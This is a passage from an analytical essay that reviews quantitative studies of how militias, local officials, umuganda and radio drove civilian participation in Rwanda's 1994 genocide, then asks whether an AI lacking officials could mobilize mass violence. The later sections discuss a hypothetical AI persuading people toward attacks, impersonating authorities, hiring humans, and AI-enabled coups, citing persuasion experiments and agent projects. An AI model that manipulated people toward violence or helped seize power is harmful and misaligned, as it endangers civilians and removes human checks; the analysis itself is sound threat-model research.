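The histories of Butare and Gitarama do not separate the effect of officials on participation from that of armed outsiders. Economists have tried to isolate parts of the state's organization by looking for chance differences between villages. Rogall used rainfall during the genocide to estimate how many civilians each armed outsider brought into the killing. With three colleagues, he also used rainfall from earlier years to study umuganda, the compulsory community work. Leander Heldring asked whether long experience of state rule, dating back to the eighteenth century, had made some Rwandans more obedient.

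### Rain on the dirt tracks

Villages with more militiamen also had more civilian killers. In Rogall's data on 1,433 villages, those with 1 percent more people prosecuted in Category 1, his measure of armed groups, had on average about 0.6 percent more prosecuted in Category 2, his measure of civilian killers. A violent party leader might have produced many of both in the same village, so this correlation does not show that the militiamen recruited the civilians. Commanders might also have sent militiamen to villages where civilians were reluctant to take part, which would make the militias look less effective than they were.

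Rogall therefore needed something that affected where militiamen went but had no other influence on civilians. Most soldiers and militiamen set out from Kigali and other towns in motor vehicles. Main roads, usually paved, connected the towns, but the rest of the journey was on dirt tracks. The genocide overlapped with a rainy season, and rain turns such tracks to mud and hides potholes. A survey in neighbouring Uganda found that public transport prices almost double in the rainy seasons. The farther a village was from the main road, the more rain added to the difficulty of reaching it.

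His instrument measures how hard a village was to reach: it is the village's distance from the main road multiplied by the rainfall along the way during the genocide. He drew the shortest line from the village to the road and averaged the rainfall in a strip around that line. The rainfall data combine satellite images with weather station readings and divide Rwanda into about 220 squares, each about 11 kilometres across.

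The estimate takes two steps:

log(M) = α + β[log(distance) × log(rain)] + X′π + γ + ε

log(K) = α′ + β′log(M̂) + X′π′ + γ′ + ε′

M is the number of people prosecuted in Category 1, and K is the number in Category 2. M̂ is the number of militiamen that the first equation predicts, so the second equation uses only differences in militia numbers that come from transport costs and the controls. X contains the controls, and γ and γ′ are separate constants for each of the 11 provinces. The coefficient of interest, β′, is the percentage increase in civilian perpetrators when the number of militiamen rises by 1 percent.

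Remote villages and wet villages differ from others in income, schooling and health, so Rogall controls for distance and rain separately. He also controls for distance multiplied by the average rain on the same route, over the same calendar days, in the ten years before 1994. The remaining variation comes from whether the route was unusually wet in 1994. His other controls are the village's population and the rain in the village itself, which might have affected malaria or the harvest. His preferred version adds population density, the number of days the RPF was present, and distances to the border, the main towns and Nyanza, the old royal capital.

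For a village at the average distance from the main road, about seven kilometres, one standard deviation more rain along the way meant 16 fewer people prosecuted in Category 1, compared with an average of 52 per village. The coefficient on the rainfall instrument was -0.509 for militiamen and 1.3 times as large for civilians, at -0.661. Since the courts prosecuted about 5.6 people in Category 2 for every one in Category 1, Rogall multiplies 5.6 by 1.3 and concludes that each additional militiaman led to 7.3 more civilian perpetrators (95 percent confidence interval about 4.4 to 10.1).

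Each prosecution is counted separately here, and courts in several places could prosecute the same man. A militiaman who visited three villages could therefore have drawn in more than twenty civilians.

The effect is about twice as large as the simple comparison suggested. Rogall's main explanation is that commanders sent men to places where few civilians were taking part. He also finds that villages in communes with a larger Tutsi minority received more militiamen, and that wet tracks deterred the militias less in those communes. Butare, with its large Tutsi minority, fits this pattern.

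### What else the rain could have kept away

The estimate is valid only if rain on the tracks changed civilian participation by changing the number of militiamen. The main concern is that mud may also have stopped other people who would have increased participation, such as civilians who travelled to kill or people who carried news of the genocide. Rogall doubts that either group mattered much, because fewer than 1 percent of people owned a car or truck, a curfew and roadblocks restricted movement, and most civilians killed close to home.

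One of his tests uses only the rain of the first five days, when the curfew should have kept civilians from travelling. The result, 1.33, is almost the same as before, but its 95 percent interval is so wide, from 0.1 to 2.5, that the test could hardly have contradicted the main estimate. The test also provides little evidence about the south, because rain in the first five days could not have delayed the men who reached Butare on 20 April.

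A more convincing test replaces the rain of 1994 with the rain of other years. If the result came from some permanent feature of remote, wet places, rain in other years should often predict participation equally well. Rogall tried every year from 1983 to 2014, and only one year's rain on the tracks had a stronger negative relationship with civilian participation than the rain of 1994. The main estimate also stayed similar when he compared villages within the same commune.

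None of these tests rules out that officials had an effect. The bourgmestre, a party leader or one of the retired officers who ran "civilian self-defense" could have reached a village by the same track as a truckload of Interahamwe. If mud kept these leaders away too, some of the 7.3 civilians joined because of local authorities. Comparing villages within a commune does not separate the two effects, because some villages were easier to reach from the communal office than others. The estimate is therefore best read as the effect of organizers who came by vehicle, most of whom were probably armed.

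Local authorities may also have helped the visiting militiamen once they arrived. Rogall cites accounts of armed groups calling all the Hutu residents together and giving them instructions. If a councilor summoned the residents, the estimate still counts everyone who joined as mobilized by the militiamen.

### Whether civilians obeyed or gave in to force

Rogall had no direct evidence of how the militiamen persuaded people, so he worked out what patterns different methods would produce in the data. If residents did not resist, the first few militiamen should have had the most influence, because a handful could organize a whole village. If residents fought back, a small group would have achieved little, and each additional man should have added more than the one before.

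Across the whole sample, each additional militiaman had less effect than the one before, which suggests that most villages did not resist. The effect of each additional militiaman grew in the roughly 9 percent of villages in communes with the most mixed Hutu and Tutsi households. These communes included Huye and Ngoma in Butare, where Hutu and Tutsi had at first defended themselves together. Rogall advises caution because this group of villages is small.

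His main estimate also fits the theory imperfectly. In the model of how the planners distributed their men, each additional militiaman recruits fewer civilians than the last, so 1 percent more militiamen should bring less than 1 percent more civilians. The estimate is 1.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.8 to 1.8. That interval includes values that agree with the model, but the data do not establish that each additional militiaman recruited fewer civilians.

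The test also cannot show that civilians took part willingly. Rogall counts a village as opposed to the militia only if its residents fought. He acknowledges that others may have opposed the killing but been too frightened to resist, and his data cannot identify them. Some of the prisoners Straus interviewed described that situation. In the abstract of his 2021 *American Economic Review* article, Rogall concludes that armed groups "invoked civilians' obedience", but his data cannot distinguish respect for authority from fear of a beating.

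### Whether radio could have replaced the militias

In his 2015 draft, Rogall argues that militiamen had to be physically present to mobilize civilians, and that radio propaganda could not have made up for their absence. To test this, he reasons that if militiamen mainly brought news that the genocide was under way, they should have made less difference where many people had radios and already knew.

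He compared communes where the share of Hutu who owned a radio was above the median with those where it was below. Militiamen appeared to have a larger effect where more people had radios, but the difference (0.716, with a standard error of 0.844) could easily be due to chance. He also found that militiamen in neighbouring villages had no detectable effect on civilians once he accounted for the number in the village itself. If news alone had been enough, it should have spread from one village to the next.

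This is weak support for such a strong claim. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about -0.9 to 2.4, so militiamen could have been much less effective or much more effective where radios were common. The ownership figures date from 1991, before RTLM existed, so they measure access to radio in general. The test also concerns only news, and radio could have helped militias in other ways even if it was a poor substitute for them. If broadcasts made listeners afraid of the Tutsi or convinced them that nobody would punish killing, militiamen would have found it easier to recruit them, and the difference would be positive, as the estimated difference is.

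Rogall's result for neighbouring villages is compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's finding that RTLM reception nearby increased militia violence. Rogall tests whether militiamen in neighbouring villages influenced a village's civilians, holding constant the number of militiamen in the village itself. A militiaman who heard RTLM and then went to the next village to kill would count as present in the village he went to.

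The claim about radio was a secondary result even in the 2015 draft, and neither the draft's abstract nor that of the 2021 article mentions it. The American Economic Association's *Mobilizing the masses to murder* (2021), a summary of the published article, refers to extremist radio only as a subject of other studies. The claim should therefore be cited as a finding of the 2015 draft.

### The estimate of 83 percent

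In the draft, Rogall also calculates that stopping the visiting soldiers and militiamen would have reduced the number of perpetrators by about 83 percent. Rogall estimates that there were 50,000 visitors. At 7.3 civilians each, they would have brought in 365,000 others, for a total of 415,000 out of roughly half a million perpetrators.

The American Economic Association's summary keeps the figure of 50,000 men and attributes ultimate responsibility for over 80 percent of Tutsi deaths to them, but it omits the draft's statement about perpetrators. In the draft, Rogall derives both claims from the same calculation by assuming that deaths rose in proportion to the number of perpetrators.

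The calculation extrapolates from an effect measured using differences in how wet the tracks were to a Rwanda in which no armed outsiders reached any village. It also depends heavily on the number of visitors. The figure of 50,000 includes both the army and the militias, and part of the army was fighting the RPF. If only half of these men visited villages, their share would fall to about 41 percent.

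Stopping the visiting militias would have left the local organizers in place. Ntaganzwa, the bourgmestre of Nyakizu, might have started massacres without help from Kigali. But the interim government would have found it much harder to break the resistance in Butare without men to send there.

The estimate matters to the question of whether foreign troops could have stopped the genocide. Dallaire maintained that 5,000 to 8,000 well-equipped soldiers would have been enough. Kuperman objected that an intervention could not have reached every part of the country in time. If Rogall is even roughly right, troops would not have needed to reach every part, because they could have stopped the militias in the towns before they spread out. He calculates that securing Kigali alone would have halved the number of deaths, assuming that each town had militiamen in proportion to its population.

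### Umuganda and rainy Saturdays

When militiamen reached a village, its residents were already used to assembling on officials' orders. Habyarimana's government had made umuganda, or community work, compulsory in 1974. On Saturdays people built roads and dug anti-erosion ditches. Local leaders supervised the work and held meetings before or after it to promote the MRND and its pro-Hutu ideology. The political content became more explicit in the early 1990s. In *Preparing for genocide*, Bonnier, Poulsen and colleagues (2020) asked whether umuganda had prepared people to take part in the genocide.

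They had no records of attendance or of how many meetings took place, so they again relied on the weather. For each village, they counted the Saturdays with more than 10 millimetres of rain between October 1990, when the war began, and March 1994. They assumed that fewer people came to umuganda on such days or that officials cancelled it. They used rain on the other six days as a check, because it could damage crops just as Saturday rain could, but could not interfere with umuganda.

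The regression, in simplified form, is:

share of Hutu prosecuted = α + β × (number of rainy Saturdays) + controls + γ + ε

The share covers Category 2 only. The controls include the number of rainy days during the rest of the week, average rainfall and the size of the Hutu population. γ is a separate constant for each commune, so the comparison is between villages under the same bourgmestre, as in Yanagizawa-Drott's study.

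*Preparing for Genocide* (2016), a presentation of the results by Bonnier, Poulsen and colleagues, reports that the average village had 18 rainy Saturdays, with a range of 4 to 32. One more rainy Saturday lowered the share of Hutu prosecuted by 0.32 percentage points from an average of 7.66 percent, a fall of about 4 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1 to 7 percent. Rain on other days had no significant effect. The published article reports that one standard deviation more rainy Saturdays, about four, reduced civilian violence by 17 percent.

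Rain on Sundays, when many Rwandans went to church, and on public holidays had no robust effect on participation, so simply bringing people together does not seem to have increased it. The effect of Saturday rain came entirely from areas where pro-Hutu parties were in power. Where opposition parties governed, the working paper *Preparing for Genocide* (Bonnier, Poulsen and colleagues, 2015, revised 2016) found suggestive evidence that villages with more rainy Saturdays instead had more participation, so the meetings there may have helped to reduce hatred.

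If this is right, the same institution could encourage violence or restrain it, depending on who ran it. But the difference may also be partly because people in some communes refused umuganda, so there were no longer meetings there for rain to cancel.

The effect is surprisingly large. Missing one of the roughly 180 Saturdays between October 1990 and March 1994 seems to have reduced participation by 4 percent. If every Saturday had mattered that much, cancelling them all would have lowered participation by 58 percentage points, but average participation was less than 8 percent. Bonnier and colleagues warn against extrapolating in this way because the relationship may not be linear. Besides cancelling a single meeting, heavy rain might also have broken people's habit of attending, or kept them from party rallies and other political gatherings on the same day. If it kept them from other gatherings,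 the study would still show that political organization mattered, but not how much of the effect was due to umuganda.

Bonnier and colleagues conclude that the meetings let local elites spread propaganda and bring people together. In their working paper, they add that leaders could practise mobilizing residents. This distinction matters to the debate about radio because a broadcast could have delivered the same propaganda but could not have accustomed people to turning out when a councilor called. RTLM was on the air for only the last nine of the 42 months studied, so most of the preparation took place without it. Of the quantitative studies, this one comes closest to measuring what local authorities contributed.

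### Long exposure to the state

*The Origins of Violence in Rwanda* (Heldring 2019) examines whether obedience had much older roots. The Rwandan kingdom expanded slowly between 1700 and 1897, when colonial rule began, so some villages came under it much earlier than others. Heldring found that an additional century of rule by the kingdom roughly doubled violence during the genocide, and that the effect was stronger for ordinary civilians than for organizers.

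In the years just before and after the genocide, however, villages with a longer history of state rule had less violence. An additional century of state rule meant 37 percent fewer violent events. This reversal is the most persuasive part of the study, because villages that were simply more violent should have been so throughout. Heldring argues that people in villages with a longer history of state rule were more likely to do what the government wanted, staying peaceful when it was fighting rebels and killing when it called for killing.

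To test this directly, he ran an experiment with 420 people who lived on either side of an abandoned eighteenth-century border of the kingdom. They played an anonymous game in which they were told to divide resources by a simple rule, though following it left them worse off. Participants from the side that the state had ruled for about a century longer followed the rule more often. Where participants were born mattered more than where they lived now, which suggests that they had learned obedience while growing up. In national surveys, people in areas with a longer history of state rule were just as likely as others to attend community meetings but less likely to speak up at them.

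The experiment is harder to interpret because it took place after the genocide. Areas with more killing later had more trials and prisoners, which might have made people there more careful about rules, so some of the obedience could be a result of the violence. Giving up a little money to follow a rule is also very different from killing a neighbour because an official ordered it.

Heldring's evidence that the state's age caused the violence relies partly on distance from Nyanza, from which the kingdom had expanded. This evidence is valid only if distance affected participation solely through the state's age. Rogall controls for distance from Nyanza because villages farther away had fewer Tutsi on average, and so fewer potential victims. Heldring replies that controlling for the Tutsi share hardly changes his result and that this share is not systematically related to the state's age. This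 makes the problem less serious, but some of it would remain if the measure of where Tutsi lived were imprecise.

Butare, the prefecture that included Nyanza, fits his argument, since participation there was low under a prefect who forbade killing and high by the end. People especially inclined to obey would have behaved this way, but people afraid of the soldiers who arrived in between might have done the same.

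Heldring also found that the state's age had a stronger effect where more people owned radios, with more violence during the genocide and less in the years around it. He suggests that radio carried the government's wishes to people already disposed to follow them. Like Rogall's test, this one concerns radio in general, and Heldring reports that RTLM's propaganda does not explain the effect of the historical state.

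### Why 22,000 militiamen might not bring 160,000 civilians

The studies of radio and visiting militias seem hard to reconcile. Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages with different radio reception and estimated that RTLM added about 22,000 people to Category 1. If each of them had brought in 7.3 civilians, as Rogall's estimate suggests, about 160,000 civilians would have joined, but Yanagizawa-Drott attributes only about 28,000 people in Category 2 to the station.

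Part of the gap arises because his total for civilians leaves out reception in neighbouring villages, which accounts for most of the militiamen.

| Source of the additional militiamen | Militiamen | Civilians expected at 7.3 each | Civilians in the radio study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reception in the same village | about 6,000 | about 44,000 | about 28,000 |
| Reception in neighbouring villages | about 16,000 | about 117,000 | Not included |

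Within the same village, the studies' estimates are consistent, given their margins of error. Full RTLM reception raised militia prosecutions by at least 0.544 log points. Multiplied by Rogall's multiplier of 1.3, this gives an expected increase of 0.71 for civilians. Yanagizawa-Drott's lowest estimate for civilians is 0.418, but its 95 percent interval extends past 0.8. If the multiplier applied in full, militiamen could have recruited all the civilians whose participation Yanagizawa-Drott attributes to RTLM, without the station persuading any of them directly.

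The larger discrepancy concerns neighbouring villages. Yanagizawa-Drott left civilians out of that part of the calculation because he found no significant effect on them. But a one standard deviation increase in radio reception nearby increased militia violence by about 48 percent, and by Rogall's estimate that should have increased civilian participation by about 66 percent. An increase of that size should have been detectable unless the data on civilians were much less precise than the data on militias.

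The most likely explanation is that the two studies measure different groups of men. Rain on the tracks affected only people who had to travel, so Rogall's estimate of 7.3 applies to outsiders whom the planners sent in. Many had military training and guns, and their arrival showed that the government wanted the killing. RTLM's recruits probably included many more local men. A youth who joined the Interahamwe in his own village after hearing a broadcast added one man to a group that might have existed anyway, whereas a truckload of soldiers could start the killing in a village where nobody had yet organized an attack.

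Rogall and Zárate-Barrera (2020), in *Yes They Can*, a study of how the genocide affected women's later lives, also distinguish between violence by outsiders and the violence that RTLM caused. They found that outsiders killed mainly adult men, often in large operations that left mass graves. They describe the violence that RTLM caused as local, directed at women and children, and usually carried out with machetes and clubs. Their claim about the victims of this local violence is uncertain, since Yanagizawa-Drott found that mothers in villages with RTLM reception had lost mainly sons. But the difference between local killers and visitors would help to explain why the estimate of 7.3 does not apply to radio.

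The court categories may also contribute, since radio reception could have moved people into Category 1 without adding militiamen who could recruit others. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because even at 4.4 civilians per militiaman, the low end of Rogall's interval, 22,000 militiamen would have brought in nearly 100,000 civilians.

### Why the shares need not add up to 100 percent

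Visiting militias account for an estimated 83 percent of participation and RTLM for 10 percent. Each figure is an estimate of how much participation would have fallen if that cause had been absent and the others had stayed the same. When causes work together, the estimates overlap because the same participation can depend on more than one cause. They therefore can't be added together to conclude that only 7 percent is left for councilors, neighbours, fear and everything else.

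Suppose that a councilor can call a village meeting and that militiamen may or may not arrive from the town.

| What happens | Men who join |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Only the councilor calls a meeting | 20 |
| Only the militiamen arrive | 30 |
| Both | 100 |

If the councilor and the militiamen both act, 100 men join. Without the militiamen, 20 would join, a reduction of 80 percent. Without the councilor, 30 would join, a reduction of 70 percent. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 150 percent because each includes the same 60 men, who join only if the councilor and the militiamen act together.

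The shares can also add up to less than 100 percent. If either the councilor or the militiamen alone could have brought out all 100 men, removing just one of them would not have changed the turnout. Each would then have a share of zero, even though only 10 men would have joined if both had been absent.

If RTLM encouraged a group of Interahamwe to drive to a village, and a councilor there called the residents to meet them, a man who joined that day could count towards the shares attributed to radio, militias and local authorities. Rogall's 83 percent therefore does not limit how much participation could have depended on local authorities, and Yanagizawa-Drott's 10 percent does not show that radio mattered only an eighth as much as the militias.

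## Could an AI without officials of its own do what local officials did?

The evidence from Rwanda suggests an argument about artificial intelligence. Suppose that an AI system, acting for itself or for a small group of people, tried to get large numbers of civilians to attack their neighbours. It can converse with millions of people at once, but no government, army or company takes its orders. The argument then runs:

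1. Mass participation in Rwanda depended on local authorities.
2. The AI has no local authorities.
3. Messages alone cannot do what local authorities did.
4. The AI therefore could not mobilize civilians on that scale by messages alone.

The conclusion is probably correct for the AI systems of 2026, but it does not apply to an AI that directs people through an existing state or to one that needs few human helpers.

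The first premise rests on evidence from one country, and "depended" is a strong word for what that evidence shows. In Butare and Gitarama, the influence of officials cannot be fully separated from that of armed men. This hardly matters here, because an AI that can only send messages has neither officials nor soldiers. A more serious doubt is that the Rwandan state reached unusually far into rural life, so officials may have been the easiest way to mobilize people there but not the only way. Elsewhere, people might follow a preacher, an employer or a group of friends.

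The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Local authorities did several things, and AI systems might be good at some of them and useless at others. Researchers have tested AI on tasks that resemble parts of this work, though for ethical reasons never with violence as the outcome.

### Persuading people

AI systems can change people's stated opinions more effectively than skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who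 had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

Much of this advantage seems to come from speed. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and reply length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

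Elections are a harder test, because many voters have already made up their minds. In a *Nature* study, Lin, Rand and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American part had 2,306 participants, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Conversations moved supporters of Donald Trump almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Rand told Scientific American that the American effect was not huge but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, and it is unclear whether it would have done as well outside an experiment.

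The effects also fade. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But most of the killing in Rwanda took place within about a month of the president's death, so persuasion would not have had to last for months to matter. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports an earlier set of experiments, found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after a month. An AI could also talk to the same person again.

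### From opinions to actions

People can move an opinion slider from 40 to 53 without giving anything up. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can also change what people do. An AI tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organization. Some participants could also raise money for the organization by clicking on a screen up to 100 times.

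The fourth experiment comparing AI with human experts also measured an action. An AI and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for seven years. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

| Outcome | Experiments | Effect of talking with an AI | Cost to the participant |
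|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a policy | AI against experts | 12.9 points at once, 1.9 points after five to ten months | None |
| Giving to charity | AI against experts | 21 pence more out of £1 | Money they had just earned |
| Signing a petition | Petitions | 12.8 percentage points more likely in one experiment, 19.7 in the other | A few minutes and their contact details |
| Clicking to raise money | Petitions | 2.3 more clicks out of a possible 100 | A short, tedious task |

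People do act on what an AI tells them, at least when the action is easy. The smallest effect in the table, on clicking, is also the least certain, because it is not statistically significant when the petition on child poverty is excluded. The outcomes use different units, so the table cannot show how quickly an AI's influence declines as actions become harder or riskier. All of these actions were also legal, and most people would approve of them. Attacking a neighbour is so much more dangerous, and so much harder on the conscience, that the results give no basis for estimating how many people an AI could persuade to do it.

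A larger effect on opinions also does not necessarily mean a larger effect on behaviour. In the petition experiments, the conversations that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and approach in one experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the other. With so few conditions, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation, but other results support the same conclusion. Telling the AI to concentrate on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points.

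The effects on opinion came mainly from people who had not supported the cause, while the effects on action came mainly from existing supporters. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the difference between persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters in politics. The pattern also resembles Straus's suggestion that RTLM mainly spurred on the most violent perpetrators, while most others joined because someone recruited them in person. An AI might therefore be better at encouraging a willing minority than at recruiting the unwilling majority.

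Even if an AI rarely persuaded anyone to attack, it could cause many attacks by talking to enough people. If one conversation in 10,000 led someone to commit an attack, 50 million conversations would lead to 5,000 attacks, though this rate is invented and no experiment supports it. The violence would still differ from Rwanda's, where attackers usually acted in large groups. People who had each responded to a private conversation would be scattered across a country and might never meet.

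### Showing that violence is permitted

Rwandan officials could tell people that nobody would punish them, and show it by letting a looter go. An AI could send the same assurance to every phone in a district, but people would have little reason to believe it unless the police and courts left offenders unpunished. RTLM, by contrast, had the support of the government and army.

No published experiment tests whether an AI can convince people that a serious crime will go unpunished. The closest evidence is about obedience and comes from a version of Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which an authority tells participants to give another person what they believe are electric shocks. Science in Poland reports that Tomasz Grzyb, Dariusz Doliński and Konrad Maj had a robot give the orders to 20 people and a professor give them to another 20. Obedience was very high in both groups.

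The result shows that some people will do apparent harm when a machine tells them to. However, the robot gave its orders in a university study, where participants could assume that psychologists had approved the procedure and would take responsibility for it. The robot therefore had the university's authority behind it, which a stranger's chatbot would not. The experiment also had only 20 people in each group, too few to detect a modest difference between the robot and the professor.

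An AI could claim authority it did not have, for instance by impersonating an official. False announcements can do great harm, as Radio Rwanda's invented warning about Bugesera did in 1992. But that warning came from the state's own station, not an impersonator. People may also learn that an order is fake by calling the mayor, checking another news source or seeing the police arrest those who acted on it. These checks depend on working communications, which Butare's prefect lost when the long-distance telephone lines went dead.

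### Knowing who people are

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed opinions only slightly more when it adapted its arguments to each person, an ability many people fear will make it persuasive. Their three experiments had 76,977 participants. They gave the models each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine other details, such as age, gender and party. Personalization increased the effect on opinions by an average of 0.43 percentage points, and no method increased it by more than one point.

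Local authorities in Rwanda used personal knowledge to identify Tutsi and round up participants, and did not need to tailor an argument to each farmer. A cell leader knew which houses belonged to Tutsi, who had stayed home from the night patrol, and whose brother might be able to fetch him. The personalization experiments show that the common fear of AI tailoring its arguments to each person is exaggerated, but they do not measure the kind of knowledge that made officials useful to the killers.

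Whether an AI could match that knowledge depends on whose records it can use. A modern government or large technology company holds far more information about people than a commune's population register did, and software can search it in seconds. An AI with no institution behind it would have to rely on what people had published or told it. It could learn a good deal about individuals, but less about local relationships, such as who owes whom a favour and whose word people trust. Recruitment in Rwanda seems to have relied largely on such relationships.

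### Bringing people together

Rwandan officials could expect residents to come when called, because residents were used to doing so for umuganda. The best-known attempt by AI systems to gather people in one place, in San Francisco in 2025, was much less successful.

In May 2025, four AI agents in AI Village, a public project in which several agents work towards a shared goal, were given the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. They wrote the story, built a website and a reply form, promoted the event and recruited a human host. On 18 June, 23 people came to a park to hear the story, according to *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* puts attendance at about 25, after 33 days of work.

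The agents needed human help even for this. They spent so long looking for a venue that the project's staff told them to stop and choose a park, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. One agent then referred to a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people, and all four agents spent four days trying to recover it while human viewers repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

These mistakes are a poor guide to what AI can do now, because the models dated from the first half of 2025 and later ones are much better at long tasks. This was also a single trial, and its agents had few followers to invite. A newer system might organize a far larger event. The more lasting difference from Rwanda is that the guests in San Francisco were volunteers who expected to enjoy themselves. The agents could not make anyone come, and people who stayed home did not have to explain their absence to neighbours.

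An AI must also get people's attention before it can invite them anywhere, whereas a councilor got it by coming to the door. In the persuasion experiments, the researchers paid participants to talk with the AI, and the median conversation in the contest against human experts lasted about 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues think getting people to engage at all may be the main obstacle to using AI to change behaviour.

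### Supervising and punishing

AI systems already manage a few workers. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, runs a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market, where an AI agent named Luna is the manager. Luna hired two full-time workers for the shop, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. At the company's café, the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers without human help, according to Fortune (2026).

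In August 2026 one of Luna's workers became the first person known to have lost a job on an AI manager's decision, after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna had written the attendance policy but lost track of it, and somebody had to tell it to look the policy up. Accounts differ on how far the decision was the AI's own. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) attributes the decision to Luna. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, writes that Luna issued repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

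Either way, the dismissal had force because Andon Labs could stop the worker's pay and keep him out of the shop. If the company had disagreed, Luna could only have sent another message. An AI that tried to punish people for refusing to join an attack would also need others to enforce the punishment. Rwandan officials could fine or jail people, but they too relied on others to back them up.

Workers may also try less hard for a machine. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025), people did the boring job of changing computer file extensions, supervised by either a person or a humanoid robot. The supervisor urged participants to continue when they paused for more than ten seconds. Of those supervised by a person, 75 percent obeyed, compared with 63 percent of those supervised by the robot. Participants changed an average of 224 files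 for the robot and 355 for the person, according to SWPS University, the researchers' institution.

Most people obeyed the robot, so a machine's lack of human authority reduced obedience but did not prevent it. However, the task was harmless, and the participants had come to the laboratory expecting to follow instructions. The experiment can't show whether the gap between the robot and the human supervisor would grow or shrink if they ordered people to do something terrible. Neither supervisor could punish a participant who refused.

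### Being there in person

Rogall's study suggests that whether armed men could get to a village mattered a great deal. An AI has no body, but it can pay people to act for it. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, advertised itself as a place where AI agents could hire people for tasks in the physical world.

So far RentAHuman's customers are mostly human. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks advertised on 31 May 2026, all but one on RentAHuman. Nearly half (378) required the worker to do something in the physical world. Only 72 were labelled as posted by an AI agent or bot, and these came from 20 account names. Users or the website supply these labels, so they are not reliable evidence that an AI chose the task. More than half of the advertisements had already been cancelled, and the rest don't show whether anyone did the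 work. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing.

The advertisements also show how a distant client can supervise work. YeckehZaare found requests for a photograph as proof in 37 percent of them, for proof of identity in 31 percent and for repeated checks in 19 percent. These methods let a client confirm that somebody has done an errand, but give the client no power over a worker who refuses, except to withhold the money.

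A market of a few hundred errands is tiny compared with the roughly 50,000 soldiers and militiamen Rogall counts, but it may grow quickly. The armed groups also frightened Rwandan villagers and showed them what the government wanted. Someone doing a paid task for an unknown client can do neither, and can go to the police if the task turns out to be a crime.

### A conversation instead of a broadcast

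The evidence that radio had limited effects may not apply to AI. RTLM broadcast the same words to everyone, while an AI can respond to each person's doubts, as a visiting councilor could. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o were 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. With GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, the difference was 52 percent. The study did not compare conversations with months of lively radio programmes, but it is a good reason not to treat RTLM's influence as an upper limit for AI.

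Radio listeners also know that others have heard the same call. Someone chatting alone with an AI on his phone learns nothing about his neighbours unless the AI tells him, and he may not believe it. A councilor who visited a man at home could answer his objections at the door, and the man could then see him go on to the next house.

An AI also might not have to persuade everyone. If it won over a few trusted local people, as Yanagizawa-Drott thinks RTLM did, they could hold the meetings and visit the houses. This is the best objection to the third premise, because an AI that started with only messages would end up with local authorities. It fits the finding that AI is most effective at moving sympathizers to act.

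But RTLM's recruits were working in a country at war, with the government and much of the army on their side. In peacetime, if a man went from house to house asking his neighbours to help him kill, they would probably refuse and the police would then step in. People in a real crisis would also hear from relatives, journalists, clergy and perhaps other AI systems telling them not to listen to the AI, whereas participants in the persuasion experiments each talked to one side only. Rwandan moderates lost in many communes because the hardliners had more armed men. Unless an AI's recruits had similar support, winning over a few people would achieve much less than it did for RTLM.

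### Taking over an existing hierarchy

The second premise, that an AI has no local authorities, matters less if the AI can use someone else's. In April 1994, Rwanda's interim government took over an administration that already reached every household.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. They think the people most likely to try are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, all of whom already control large organizations. Their main worry is that AI would make other people's cooperation unnecessary, rather than that it would rouse the public. Even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems loyal to one person did their work, that check would disappear.

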